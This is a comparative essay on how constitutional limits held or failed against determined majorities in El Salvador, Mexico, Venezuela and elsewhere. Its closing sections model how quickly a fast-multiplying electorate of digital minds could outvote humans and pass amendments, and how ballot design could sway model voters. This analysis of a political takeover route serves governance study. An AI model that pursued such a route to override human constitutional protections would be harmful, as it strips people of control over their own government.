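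Venezuela's 1999 constitution contains a much weaker clause, which lets the president call a constituent assembly. In 2007 Chávez put 69 amendments to a referendum instead of using the clause, and lost (Suárez 2026, *Hugo Chávez and the Legalization of Dictatorship in Venezuela*). Fourteen months later he won a second referendum, which abolished term limits. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, used the clause in 2017, after the opposition had won control of the legislature. He held no referendum first, and the new assembly bypassed the opposition and passed laws itself instead of writing a constitution.

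Germany's Article 146 sets no procedure for adopting a new constitution, so a digital bloc that fell short of two thirds of parliament could try Chávez's route there.

### El Salvador's unamendable rule

El Salvador's 1983 constitution limited presidents to one five-year term at a time, and six provisions protected that limit. One took away the citizenship rights of anyone who promoted re-election. Another declared that violating the rule of alternation in the presidency "compels insurrection". Article 248 forbade any amendment of the rules on alternation (Olmedo 2025, *From Term Limits to No Limits*).

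Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019. In February 2021 his party, New Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, a two-thirds majority. On 1 May, the new Assembly's first day, the party and its allies voted with 64 votes to dismiss all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that reviews laws. They accused the judges of obstructing the health ministry during the pandemic. The judges got no hearing. A deputy read out the names of five replacements, although the constitution required a list from the judicial council. Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo report in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* that the old judges declared their removal unconstitutional that night. Police still escorted the new judges into the building.

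On 3 September, 125 days later, the new judges ruled that Bukele could stand again. The constitution disqualified anyone who had been president in the preceding term, and the judges interpreted this as the previous president, not the sitting one. Article 248 did not prevent the ruling, because nobody had amended the constitution. Bukele won the election of 4 February 2024 with about 85% of the vote.

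### An election on the wrong side of the vote

The ruling still did not allow a third consecutive term, and El Salvador had a rule that delayed constitutional amendments. One Assembly had to approve an amendment by a simple majority and the next had to ratify it by two thirds, so voters could intervene between the two votes. In 2017 the Constitutional Chamber had added that the first vote must come at least six months before the end of an Assembly's term.

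The outgoing Assembly ignored this. On 29 April 2024, in the last days of its term, it voted to let a single Assembly approve and ratify amendments by a three-quarters majority. Two Assemblies voted on this change, as the rule required, but voters had already elected the second one 85 days before the first vote. *With a Stroke of the Pen, Bukele Rewrites Constitution* (Gressier 2025) notes that neither Bukele nor his party had mentioned the plan during the campaign.

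The new Assembly ratified the change on 29 January 2025 by 57 votes to 3. According to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress Amended Constitution Article 248 for Enhanced Legislative Efficiency* (2024), one deputy had called it "one more lock" because three quarters of the votes is a higher threshold than two thirds. Germany also lets one parliament amend its constitution alone, with a smaller majority. But New Ideas held 54 of the 60 seats in the new Assembly, so it could reach the required 45 votes by itself. Amnesty International objected in *El Salvador* (2025) that the change drastically reduced the space for public debate.

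The party first used the new procedure in February, to end public funding for political parties. On 31 July it used it again to approve and ratify amendments that allow indefinite presidential re-election, lengthen the presidential term to six years and abolish the second round of presidential elections. The vote was again 57 to 3. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas Relied on Diario Oficial Certifications to Ratify Constitutional Amendments* (2025) reports that the process ran from 4:34 to 9:57 p.m., while Olmedo puts it at three hours and 47 minutes.

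Article 248 still forbade changes to the rules on alternation. El Salvador's Assembly broke this prohibition but left it in the text, whereas Portugal's parliament had rewritten its list of protected principles in 1989. Citizens filed a challenge that August with the court whose judges the Assembly had installed.

### The mandate from voters

Dinero's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba reformas para reelección presidencial indefinida* reports that Ernesto Castro, the Assembly's president, said the amendments gave the people more power through the vote. Bukele wrote that 90% of developed countries let their head of government stand indefinitely "and nobody cares", according to The Tico Times' *El Salvador’s Bukele Challenges Critics Over Indefinite Re-Election Reform* (2025). In July 2026 he was still arguing that every sovereign nation may choose its own constitutional model and that Salvadorans'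 will and the results should decide the matter, according to El Salvador in English's *Bukele Exposes What He Calls WOLA’s Double Standard Toward El Salvador* (2026).

Most of the countries he has in mind are parliamentary democracies, where parliament can remove the head of government at any time. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had also advised in 2021 that indefinite presidential re-election is contrary to representative democracy. Bukele's popularity is harder to dismiss. Olmedo cites a survey in which 67.3% of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him. But 57.9% thought they might suffer for criticising him or the government, so it is hard to know how freely people answer such questions or vote.

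The Assembly has kept using its power to amend the constitution. The July 2025 amendments were agreements 2 and 3. The Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Acuerdo de Reforma Constitucional N° 6* (2026) followed by March 2026 and opens by citing the rights to life, liberty and security.

### Mexico's judicial reform

Mexico's governing coalition, led by the Morena party, mostly followed the rules. Constitutional amendments need the votes of two thirds of the members present in each house of Congress and approval by a majority of the 32 state legislatures. In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed that voters should elect all judges. The coalition campaigned on the proposal, and in June it won about 54% of the vote for the lower house and 364 of its 500 seats. It was three seats short of two thirds in the Senate, but three opposition senators changed sides.

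Mexico's lower house passed the judicial reform on 4 September and the Senate passed it on 11 September, by 86 votes to 41. Enough state legislatures had ratified it by the next day, and it became law on 15 September. It cut the Supreme Court from eleven justices to nine and shortened their terms from fifteen years to twelve, according to JURIST's *Mexico Supreme Court narrowly gives clearance to controversial judicial reforms* (2024). Critics cited by International IDEA (2024) feared that it would politicise the courts and give organised crime more influence over them.

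Opposition parties asked the Supreme Court to annul parts of the reform. While the case was pending, the coalition passed another amendment, which barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments and applied to cases already under way. The lower house approved it on 30 October, and it took effect after publication the next day.

The justices met on 5 November regardless. Justice Juan Luis González Alcántara proposed a compromise under which voters would elect Supreme Court justices and electoral magistrates but not other judges, as described in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico to move forward with judicial elections after Supreme Court stalemate*. Annulment required eight of the eleven votes, and his proposal got seven. Alberto Pérez Dayán, whom opponents of the reform had counted on, said the Court had no power "to say what the Constitution should or should not include", according to Naked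 Capitalism's *After Weeks of Political Chaos and Uncertainty, Mexico’s Judicial Coup Fizzles* (2024).

Chief Justice Norma Piña then suggested that six votes should be enough. Dillon (2024), in *SCJN Closes Judicial Reform Debate in Morena's Favor*, writes that the constitution required only six, presumably because the reform had set that number for the smaller court. Piña's colleagues refused, and a single judge's vote decided the case, as in Turkey in 2008.

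An eighth vote might not have saved the other judges' posts. Reuters' *Mexico Supreme Court fails to block some elements of judicial reform* (2024) reported that President Claudia Sheinbaum, who had taken office in October, argued that the Court had no authority to review the reform. Eight of the justices had also announced their resignations a week earlier.

Sheinbaum had a better claim to a mandate than Bukele, because Mexicans knew about the reform before they voted. But her coalition held 73% of the seats in the lower house, almost twenty points more than its share of the vote. Turnout was only about 13% when Mexicans first elected judges in June 2025.

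### How long the changes took

| Change | First step | Last step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela: new constitution | Decree, 2 February 1999 | Referendum, 15 December 1999 | 316 days |
| El Salvador: second consecutive term | New judges, 1 May 2021 | Court ruling, 3 September 2021 | 125 days |
| El Salvador: amendment by one Assembly | First vote, 29 April 2024 | Ratification, 29 January 2025 | 275 days |
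| El Salvador: indefinite re-election | First vote, 31 July 2025 | Ratification, the same evening | Under 5½ hours |
| Mexico: election of judges | Lower house vote, 4 September 2024 | Publication, 15 September 2024 | 11 days |

Venezuela took the longest of these cases because Chávez went to the voters three times, and each campaign took weeks. Requiring more institutions to consent did much less to slow a government that controlled them. Mexico's reform needed approval from at least seventeen state legislatures and got it in about a day. India's 39th Amendment passed both houses and the required states in four days.

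El Salvador's delay rule also required much less than the 275 days that passed. The new Assembly first met on 1 May 2024, two days after the old one had voted, and could have ratified the change almost at once. A rule that requires votes by two successive Assemblies can therefore impose a delay of only a few days if the first vote comes late enough in the term. Requiring a minimum number of months between the votes would prevent this.

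These times don't include how long each government took to win its majority. Bukele founded New Ideas in 2018, and it had two thirds of the Assembly by 2021, which is fast for a human party. Winning a majority is the stage that would shorten most for a party whose voters could be copied.

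## How long the limits held: the cases compared with the wider record

Mexico's coalition took eleven days to change how the country picks its judges, which is near the short end of a wide range. South Africa's National Party took almost five years to remove Coloured voters from the Cape's common roll, and India's basic structure doctrine has outlasted every government that disliked it. The table measures time from a majority's first formal step against a limit, such as a bill, a decree or the replacement of judges.

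| Limit | First move against it | Gave way | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: eternity clause | None by a determined majority | Stands | – | – |
| India: basic structure doctrine | April 1973 | Stands | – | Government promoted friendly judges, then lost the 1977 election |
| South Africa: Black voters on the Cape roll | 1929 | April 1936 | About 7 years | Merger of the largest white parties |
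| Turkey: ban on the Welfare Party | January 1998 | November 2002 | 4 years 10 months | Successor parties |
| South Africa: Coloured voters on the Cape roll | June 1951 | March 1956 | 4 years 8 months | Enlarged Senate |
| Turkey: secularism clause, as applied to headscarves | February 2008 | 2010 | Over 2 years | Officials stopped enforcing the ban; the clause stands |
| New Caledonia: closed electoral roll | Early 2024 | May 2026, in part | About 2 years | Organic law |
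| Hungary: constitution of 1989 | July 2010 | January 2012 | About 18 months | One party with two thirds of the seats |
| Venezuela: constitution of 1961 | February 1999 | December 1999 | 316 days | Constituent assembly |
| El Salvador: ban on a second consecutive term | May 2021 | September 2021 | 125 days | New judges |
| Hungary: Fidesz's entrenched rules | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 months | Opponents with two thirds of the seats |
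| Zimbabwe: reserved white seats | August 1987 | September 1987 | Weeks | Government waited for the guarantee to expire |
| Weimar Germany: two-thirds rule | March 1933 | March 1933 | Under 3 weeks | Arrests, threats and promises |
| Mexico: two-thirds rule, on electing judges | September 2024 | September 2024 | 11 days | Coalition plus three opposition senators |
| El Salvador: ban on amending the rules on alternation | July 2025 | July 2025 | Under 5½ hours | Assembly majority ignored it |

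Deciding which step counts as the first takes some judgement. Counting from the president's proposal in February 2024 would give Mexico seven months instead of eleven days. Zimbabwe's reserved seats look weak here only because the government waited seven years before taking the first step.

### Elections, courts, voting rules and outsiders

Only India's doctrine survived intact after a determined majority attacked it, and the attack ended because the government lost an election. In most of the other cases, the limit gave way before the next election or the government won that election too, as South Africa's National Party did in 1953 and Hungary's Fidesz did in 2014.

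Governments that stayed in office usually acquired a friendlier court, as in Hungary, Turkey, Zimbabwe and El Salvador. The threat of replacement may sometimes be enough, since Venezuela's judges had already yielded when the assembly replaced most of them. In India, the chief justices Gandhi had promoted had not overruled Kesavananda by the time she lost office.

Strijdom's enlargement of the Senate is the clearest example of a majority changing the body that votes. Mugabe's appointees, Fidesz's electoral law and the annulment of the Communists' seats in 1933 also helped governments towards a two-thirds majority. A supermajority rule gives little protection if an ordinary law or a decree can change who casts the votes.

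No outside body in these cases made a determined national majority keep its promises, though the southern African tribunal tried in Zimbabwe. France kept New Caledonia's roll closed against the wishes of many of the territory's other voters, but only until French politicians decided to reopen it.

These conditions overlap. A government that keeps winning elections can appoint judges, change the voting rules and wait for foreign critics to lose interest, so whether it loses office may by itself explain most of the difference. Fifteen cases are too few to test that, and most of them are famous because something dramatic happened. Larger datasets help, though each measures something slightly different.

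### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 constitutions of independent states since 1789, excluding the United Kingdom. Countries had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years. They estimated that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. The risk of replacement peaks at around 10 years and again at around 35.

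Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), puts the typical lifespan at nineteen years. The publisher's page gives nine, which must be an error, since even the 2007 estimate was twice as long.

A more recent count found longer lifespans in some regions. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, reports a mean lifespan of 43 years for the 95 constitutions of Western Europe, the United States and Canada, 52 years for those of Oceania, and 15 years for those of Latin America and the Caribbean. None of the 25 countries in the first group has adopted a new constitution this century. France had thirteen constitutions before 1945, lasting about twelve years each, and has had two since.

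Jones leaves out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, where many newer constitutions are, and counts the United Kingdom's unwritten constitution as a single one dating from 1689. Without the United Kingdom, the Western mean would fall from 43 years to about 40. The Latin American averages are also inconsistent. Jones gives 18 years for constitutions from before 1945 and 31 for later ones, but 15 for all of them, perhaps because some of these figures are averages of national averages.

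Neither count measures how long a limit inside a constitution lasts. Elkins and colleagues record a constitution as replaced only when politicians bypass its amendment procedure. By that definition, Turkey's 1982 constitution survived the 2017 referendum, and El Salvador's 1983 constitution survived the introduction of indefinite re-election. The South Africa Act lasted until 1961, five years after Parliament removed its protection for Coloured voters.

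This matters for their result on ease of amendment. They estimated the difficulty of each amendment procedure from how often countries with similar procedures amended their constitutions, after allowing for wars, coups and other pressures. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than the average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

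In their explanation, a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows can amend the text, persuade judges to reinterpret it, or replace it. If the first two are easy, the constitution survives because the leader can gain that power without replacing it. If they are hard, the leader may replace it, as in their example of Chávez. A rigid amendment rule may therefore push a determined majority from the fourth step towards the fifth.

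Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions lasted longer where a court could review laws. They had predicted this because judges can adapt an awkward text, which makes replacing it less necessary, rather than because they expected judges to restrain leaders.

### Whether amendment rules slow change

Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, argue that entrenchment is less common in practice than constitutional theory assumes. They found that most of the constitutions they studied, from democratic countries and states within them, are revised frequently. The drafters often aimed instead to control judges and officials by writing very specific rules and updating them as circumstances changed. That can work well while the people who update the rules are the ones who need protection, but it does little for a minority that fears the next majority.

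Researchers disagree about whether the amendment procedure makes much difference. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that the procedure predicted change less well than what they call amendment culture, a country's shared attitudes to amending its constitution. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. *Social Capital Institutional Rules and Constitutional Amendment Rates* cites six studies that found rigid rules reduced the number of amendments and four, including Ginsburg and Melton's, that found no such effect.

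Part of the trouble is that amendment difficulty is hard to measure. *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules* (Garoupa and Botelho, 2021) compared several indicators of difficulty across 37 countries and found that they agreed less than they should if they measured the same thing. The paper's own index puts Germany among the countries with the most demanding procedures and Denmark at the easy end. Yet Germany amends the Basic Law often, while Denmark requires an election between two parliamentary votes and then a referendum, and has not amended its constitution since 1953.

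A simple count also gives a spelling correction the same weight as the abolition of a supreme court. The political scientist George Tsebelis studied democracies and gave more weight to significant amendments. According to Garoupa and Botelho's summary of the findings, high rigidity makes such amendments rare, while low rigidity allows them but does not guarantee them.

Tsebelis's result is more relevant to determined majorities than a count of every amendment, and it is some evidence that supermajority rules limit change. But a rule can lower the average rate of change by stopping the many governments that lack the votes, without slowing the few that have them. Fidesz in 2010 and Bukele's party in 2025 met their thresholds without needing any opposition votes.

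### What European courts did with amendments

About four in five of the national constitutions in force at the end of 2015 gave some of their contents extra protection against amendment, according to political scientist Michael Hein's dataset of 860 constitutions since 1776. This category is wider than Roznai's eternity clauses because it includes clauses that only make certain parts harder to amend than the rest, as well as bans on amendment that last a few years or apply in wartime.

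Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* examined 114 decisions by the highest courts of European countries from 1945 to 2016. In 28 of them, judges used an entrenchment clause to annul an amendment, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990. Hein judged that only about a third of these, nine or ten rulings, helped to protect essentials such as democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Hein argued that most of the annulments restricted democratic self-rule without good reason, and that the clauses are therefore not an effective tool of militant democracy.

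Sorting rulings in this way requires a view about what a constitution is for. When Turkey's judges annulled the headscarf amendments of 2008, defenders of the secular order would say they protected an essential principle, while critics would say they overrode three quarters of parliament to keep some women out of universities. Someone who disagreed with Hein about a handful of such cases would get a noticeably different fraction, but even a generous reader would be unlikely to raise it from a third to a large majority.

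Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* widened the set to 153 decisions and found that courts mostly left amendments alone. The courts' behaviour depended mainly on how democratic the country was, how politicised judicial appointments were, and how fragmented the party system was. Politicised appointments are a particular problem for anyone relying on judges as a defence, because the governments most likely to attack a constitution are also likely to want their own people on the court.

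### How long the US Supreme Court resists

The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought that ordinary retirements and deaths would bring most courts into line with elected governments without any packing. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), he calculated that a new justice had joined the US Supreme Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term, often enough to tip a divided court. Franklin Roosevelt, who fought the Court over his New Deal economic programme in the 1930s, was unlucky to wait four years for his first vacancy. His plan to enlarge the Court failed, but he had still appointed five justices by the end of his second term.

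Dahl then examined the 78 cases in which the Court had annulled federal laws. In about half of them the law was more than four years old, so the majority that passed it might have disappeared. He therefore concentrated on the 38 cases in which the Court had acted within four years of the law's passage. Of these, 23 concerned major policies, and in 17 of those Congress and the president eventually got the policy they wanted.

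The other six were hardly victories for the Court over a determined majority. Two involved laws punishing supporters of the defeated Confederacy, and the laws' backers in Congress were already losing strength. In another, the Court ended a New Deal scheme that Roosevelt had come to find embarrassing. Dahl classed the remaining three as unclear.

Some of the delays were long, though. Outside the New Deal, Congress overcame four of the Court's decisions on major policies in less than a year, while six others came from three disputes that lasted much longer:

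| Policy | First annulment | Policy secured | Delay | How the majority prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | 1895 | 1913 | 18 years | Constitutional amendment |
| Compensation for injured dock workers | 1920 | 1932 | 12 years | Third version of the law |
| Ban on child labour | 1918 | 1941 | 23 years | New law and new justices |

That dispute lasted a quarter of a century, counting from the first child labour law in 1916. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that courts protect the weak. Dahl found few early rulings that protected basic liberties against Congress, and more that protected slaveholders, white citizens or employers at other people's expense.

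These disputes concerned ordinary laws, so a majority could respond by amending the constitution, as it did over income tax. A court that reviews amendments can close that route, as India's has done. Dahl also had to assume that a majority in Congress and the president together represented a majority of the public, and he admitted that the evidence for this was thin. Justices also serve considerably longer now than they did in 1957, and Jimmy Carter completed a term without appointing one. Even so, Dahl expected the Court to do best against weak or short-lived majorities, and India's experience fits that view better than the idea that a court can hold out indefinitely, because Gandhi's majority lost power in 1977.

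### Presidents who tried to outstay their terms

Term limits allow a cleaner test than most constitutional rules because everyone knows when a president should leave. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, by Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, showed that leaders who stayed on had mostly amended the constitution and sometimes replaced it. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), later covered 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards and included failed attempts, which nobody had collected before.

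About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. None simply ignored the constitution. About 66% of the attempts involved amending it, and the others included writing a new constitution that restarted the count, asking judges to reinterpret the limit, postponing elections, and installing a loyal successor.

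About two thirds of the presidents who tried to stay in office past their term limits succeeded. Attempts to amend the constitution failed 40% of the time, usually because of widespread popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to parliament. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop an attempt, when it refused to let Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. He had already won a second term through an earlier amendment. Niger's court tried to stop an attempt there but failed. Judges contributed to 30% of the successful attempts.

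The less visible methods of evading limits succeeded more often than amendment. Writing a new constitution worked every time, and asking the courts failed only once. Versteeg and colleagues point out that an amendment is a visible event around which the opposition can organise. This fits Elkins and colleagues' account of why written limits matter. Citizens will seldom risk confronting a leader alone, but a clear rule lets them recognise the same violation at the same time and expect others to join in. A court ruling on the meaning of "the preceding term", like the one El Salvador's new judges issued in 2021, is harder to organise against.

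Comparing the methods may mislead, because presidents choose the method that suits them. A president who controls the judges is already powerful and might have won an amendment too. These presidents also differ from a determined majority of voters. Mass protest can defeat a leader who has lost the public's support, but it is less clearly a defence against a policy that most of the public wants.

### Majorities that never tried

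Most of these figures suffer from selection bias, meaning that the cases in the data differ systematically from those left out. A limit that worked perfectly would deter every majority from attacking it, so there would be no case to count.

Suppose a hundred majorities want to break a limit. Eighty expect to fail and never try. Of the twenty that try, fifteen succeed. A researcher who counts only attempts will conclude that the limit fails three times out of four, although it stopped 85 of the hundred.

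The term-limit study partly avoids this because it includes every president whose time was up. If a third of them tried to stay and two thirds of those succeeded, about 22% outstayed their limit. That is a much better record for term limits than the two-thirds success rate among presidents who tried to stay suggests. But the 78% who left on time include people who were tired, unpopular or content to go, so that share overstates what the limits achieved.

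Deterrence is occasionally visible. Mugabe waited for the protection of the white seats to expire, and Malan left Coloured voters on the common roll for the 1953 election. Both limits count as failures in the first table, but each restrained a hostile government for years. Hein's court rulings and Dahl's annulled laws cannot show successes of this kind.

The opposite mistake is to credit a limit that nobody wanted to break, which may be true of Germany's eternity clause.

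Elkins and colleagues cite Mexico's 1917 ban on presidential re-election as a model of a limit that leaders respect, and attribute this to the constitution's great legitimacy. But Congress relaxed the ban in the 1920s so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could return. He won the 1928 election but was assassinated before taking office. Congress restored the full ban in 1933, and every president since has left after one term. For most of that time, though, a single party held the presidency, and its other politicians had good reason to want their own turn.

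## What the defences would do against an electorate that doubles in months

The electorates in these cases hardly changed in size from one vote to the next, so a party that wanted a two-thirds majority had to win people over, lock them up or change how votes became seats. Digital voters could reach the same share by multiplying, and fairly simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how long each defence would delay them.

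### From half the votes to two thirds

Let *r* be the number of digital voters for every human voter. Digital voters then make up *r*/(1 + *r*) of the electorate. Suppose that all of them vote for an amendment, that all humans vote against it, and that the number of human voters stays the same. An amendment that needs a share *t* of the votes passes once *r*/(1 + *r*) = *t*, which rearranges to:

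*r* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A united bloc of digital voters makes up half the electorate when there is one digital voter per human, two thirds when there are two, and three quarters when there are three. Raising the threshold from half to two thirds therefore delays the bloc by one doubling time, the time it takes the number of digital voters to double. Raising it from half to three quarters delays the bloc by about 1.6 doubling times (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

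A digital electorate that starts at 1% of voters and doubles every six months would match the human electorate in about 3.3 years, after 6.6 doublings. It would have two thirds of the votes six months later, and three quarters three and a half months after that. Its share would rise slowly at first, to 14% after two years, then reach 39% after three and 72% after four.

Elections make the delay from the two-thirds threshold uneven. Suppose the country elects its parliament by proportional representation every four years, and digital voters have 1% of the vote at one election and 72% at the next. They win a simple majority and an amending majority on the same day, so the two-thirds rule doesn't delay them. It delays them only if an election falls in the six months when their share is between half and two thirds, and then it does so for a whole term. The chance of that is one in eight, so the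 average delay is still six months. An electoral system like Hungary's, which can turn half the votes into two thirds of the seats, removes even that chance.

The formula uses votes cast rather than registered voters. If every digital voter voted and only three in five humans did, 0.6 digital voters per human would be enough for half the votes.

### How fast a digital electorate might grow

A doubling time of six months keeps the sums easy and is close to some published figures. Caviola and Saad asked their respondents how long after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Joining these medians into one curve is a simplification, because respondents gave each answer separately, but the resulting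 curve doubles about every five weeks in the second year, every 3.6 months in years three to five, and every six months in years six to ten.

Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. Among those who did not answer "never", the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years, because a few people expected growth to take centuries. Respondents also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. One pointed out that digital minds are presumably easy to make in such a world, which favours fast growth.

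The main argument for rapid growth is that training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first digital mind could run thousands or millions of copies soon afterwards. Respondents said that shortages of energy and capital, weak demand, public opposition, and government bans or limits on the rate of production could slow this growth. One respondent imagined people creating a million digital minds within five years, then realising what they had done and stopping, so that the billionth might arrive only hundreds of years later.

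Existing hardware also makes the 1% starting point uncertain. If a country gave digital minds the vote after companies had already made huge numbers of them, they could have half the votes at their first election. Respondents expected production to be concentrated in a few countries, especially the United States and China. A quarter of a billion digital citizens would roughly match the number of American adults.

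Computing capacity is easier to measure than minds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when it found roughly sixfold annual growth. It estimates that the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. The amount of work that AI agents can do on the available chips has grown faster still, by 4.6 times in a year.

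| Measure | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times a year | 9 months |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | 3 times a year | 7½ months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, reported November 2026 | 4.6 times a year | 5½ months |
| Median forecast, from a million to a billion humans' welfare capacity | 1,000 times in 3 years | 3½ months |
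| Median forecast, from a billion to a trillion | 1,000 times in 5 years | 6 months |

The hardware figures show that a doubling time of months would not require hardware to grow much faster than it does now, but neither they nor the survey forecast the number of voters. A few enormous minds could account for most of the welfare capacity and still have only a few votes. Companies can use new chips to run larger models instead of more of them, and most AI work may never involve a digital mind.

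### When digital voters disagree

So far every digital voter has voted the same way, which no large human group does. Let *c* be the share of digital voters who support an amendment and *h* the share of humans who do. For each human voter there are *cr* + *h* votes in favour out of 1 + *r*. Setting that share equal to *t* gives:

*r* = (*t* − *h*)/(*c* − *t*)

This holds when *h* is below *t*, meaning that humans alone would not pass the amendment. As digital voters multiply, total support approaches *c* but never exceeds it, so the amendment never passes if *c* is no higher than *t*.

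Suppose 70% of digital voters and 30% of humans favour the amendment. Reaching one half still takes one digital voter per human, as it did for the united bloc. Reaching two thirds now takes eleven per human, because that is close to the 70% ceiling on total support. If the digital electorate doubles every six months, a two-thirds rule delays the amendment by 21 months after support reaches one half, compared with six months for the united bloc. A three-quarters rule blocks it permanently.

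The table keeps human support at 30%, which happens to be the share of citizens that Caviola and Saad's median respondent expected to favour civil rights for digital minds. (Support for rights is not support for rewriting a constitution, so the match is only illustrative.)

| Digital voters in favour | *r* for one half | *r* for two thirds | *r* for three quarters | Delay from half to two thirds, doubling every 6 months |
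|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 9 months |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 10 months |
| 80% | 0.7 | 2.8 | 9 | 12 months |
| 70% | 1 | 11 | Never | 21 months |
| 60% | 2 | Never | Never | No end |

Supermajority rules therefore restrain a divided digital electorate, perhaps permanently, but barely slow a united one. A small shift in digital voters' support makes a large difference. If 72% of them are in favour, reaching a two-thirds majority takes about seven digital voters per human, but if 68% are, it takes more than 27. Persuading four digital voters in a hundred to change sides would delay that majority by two doubling times, or a year in this example. Humans who had lost their majority might do better by campaigning among digital voters than by raising the threshold.

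### How alike copies would vote

Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. An electorate with that much variety might split on most questions. Mass copying reduces that variety, because it fills the electorate with copies of whatever mind somebody chose.

Current language models offer some evidence of how similarly digital minds might vote, although nobody has shown that these models are digital minds. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the policy questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. The average agreement score was 92.3% among nineteen leading models from different families, compared with 88.6% among politicians of the same party. On that evidence, digital voters would agree on policy at least as closely as members of one party do, even if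 they came from many developers.

The agreement weakened when models had to decide something concrete. Barmettler gave nine of them the official booklets for 48 federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. One refused almost every time. Of the other eight, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 98% of the referendums and xAI's Grok 4.20 in 60%. Grok voted yes three times out of 48, and the French company Mistral's model eight times. Both models rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have been averse to change in general. Copies of a model like that would vote against nearly any amendment to an existing constitution, including one meant to protect humans.

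Copies of a single model should agree more than different models do, but Barmettler's results suggest that this depends on how each copy receives the question. GPT-5.4's votes were 98% consistent across Switzerland's four national languages, but those of Mistral's model were only 50% consistent. Two copies of Mistral's model could cancel out each other's votes because one had read the booklet in German and the other in Italian.

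Copies would also have different experiences after copying, so their views might diverge. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, come closest to testing this. They gave several smaller models the profiles of 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals, and had the models make the same choices. They then placed the humans and their simulated counterparts on a map, with those who chose alike close together. Even with thousands of different profiles, the simulated voters' positions varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the humans' did.

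Yet the choices were sensitive to how the question was presented. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of them, and labelling the ends of a left–right scale changed 20% to 28%. If digital voters behaved like this, whoever designed the ballot could shift millions of votes at once. Printing the options in random order would make some of those votes cancel out and push *c* towards one half.

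*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) adds that models resemble one another more than they resemble human readers, even on a task with no correct answer. It also cites an earlier finding that models' errors grow more alike as models become more capable. If that trend continued, a digital electorate drawn from many developers' models might become more united without anybody planning it.

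Ownership could have the same effect. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it to customers who run their own models, so this concentration does not mean that five companies would choose the voters. But a few firms could decide which AI systems got hardware.

None of these experiments asked a model to vote on its own interests. A question such as whether to tax land to pay for computing power might unite digital voters who disagree about everything else, much as pensions can unite older people across parties. It seems reasonable to expect *c* to be close to one for identical copies, and lower and harder to predict for a mixed population on most other subjects. Digital voters would be most likely to agree with one another on the constitutional rules that matter most to humans.

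### Why delay rules last longer

A rule that requires four years between two votes on an amendment delays a majority by four years, whether its numbers double every six months or every six days. A supermajority threshold delays it by a fixed number of doublings, so the delay gets shorter as growth speeds up. The last column below gives the threshold that would hold back a united bloc for four years after it reached half the votes.

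| Doubling time | From 1% to half | From half to two thirds | Growth during a four-year wait | Threshold with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13 years | 2 years | 4-fold | 80% |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 1 year | 16-fold | 94% |
| 9 months | 5 years | 9 months | 40-fold | 97.6% |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 6 months | 256-fold | 99.6% |
| 3 months | 1.7 years | 3 months | 65,536-fold | 99.998% |

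A four-year wait is an ordinary rule compared with a 99.6% threshold, which would be unworkable in any country because any group of one in 250 voters could block every amendment.

But the wait would no longer give the same voters time to think again, which is why American states introduced delays in 1776. A bloc that began a four-year wait with half the votes and doubled every six months would have 99.6% at the end. At least 255 of every 256 digital voters in the second vote would not have existed at the first. The proportion could be higher still if, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, owners often delete older minds and replace them with copies of the newest edition. The second vote would almost certainly confirm the first, so humans could use the time to bargain, move their property or prepare, but could not expect to win.

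They would not be governing in the meantime either, since a digital majority could pass ordinary laws throughout the four years.

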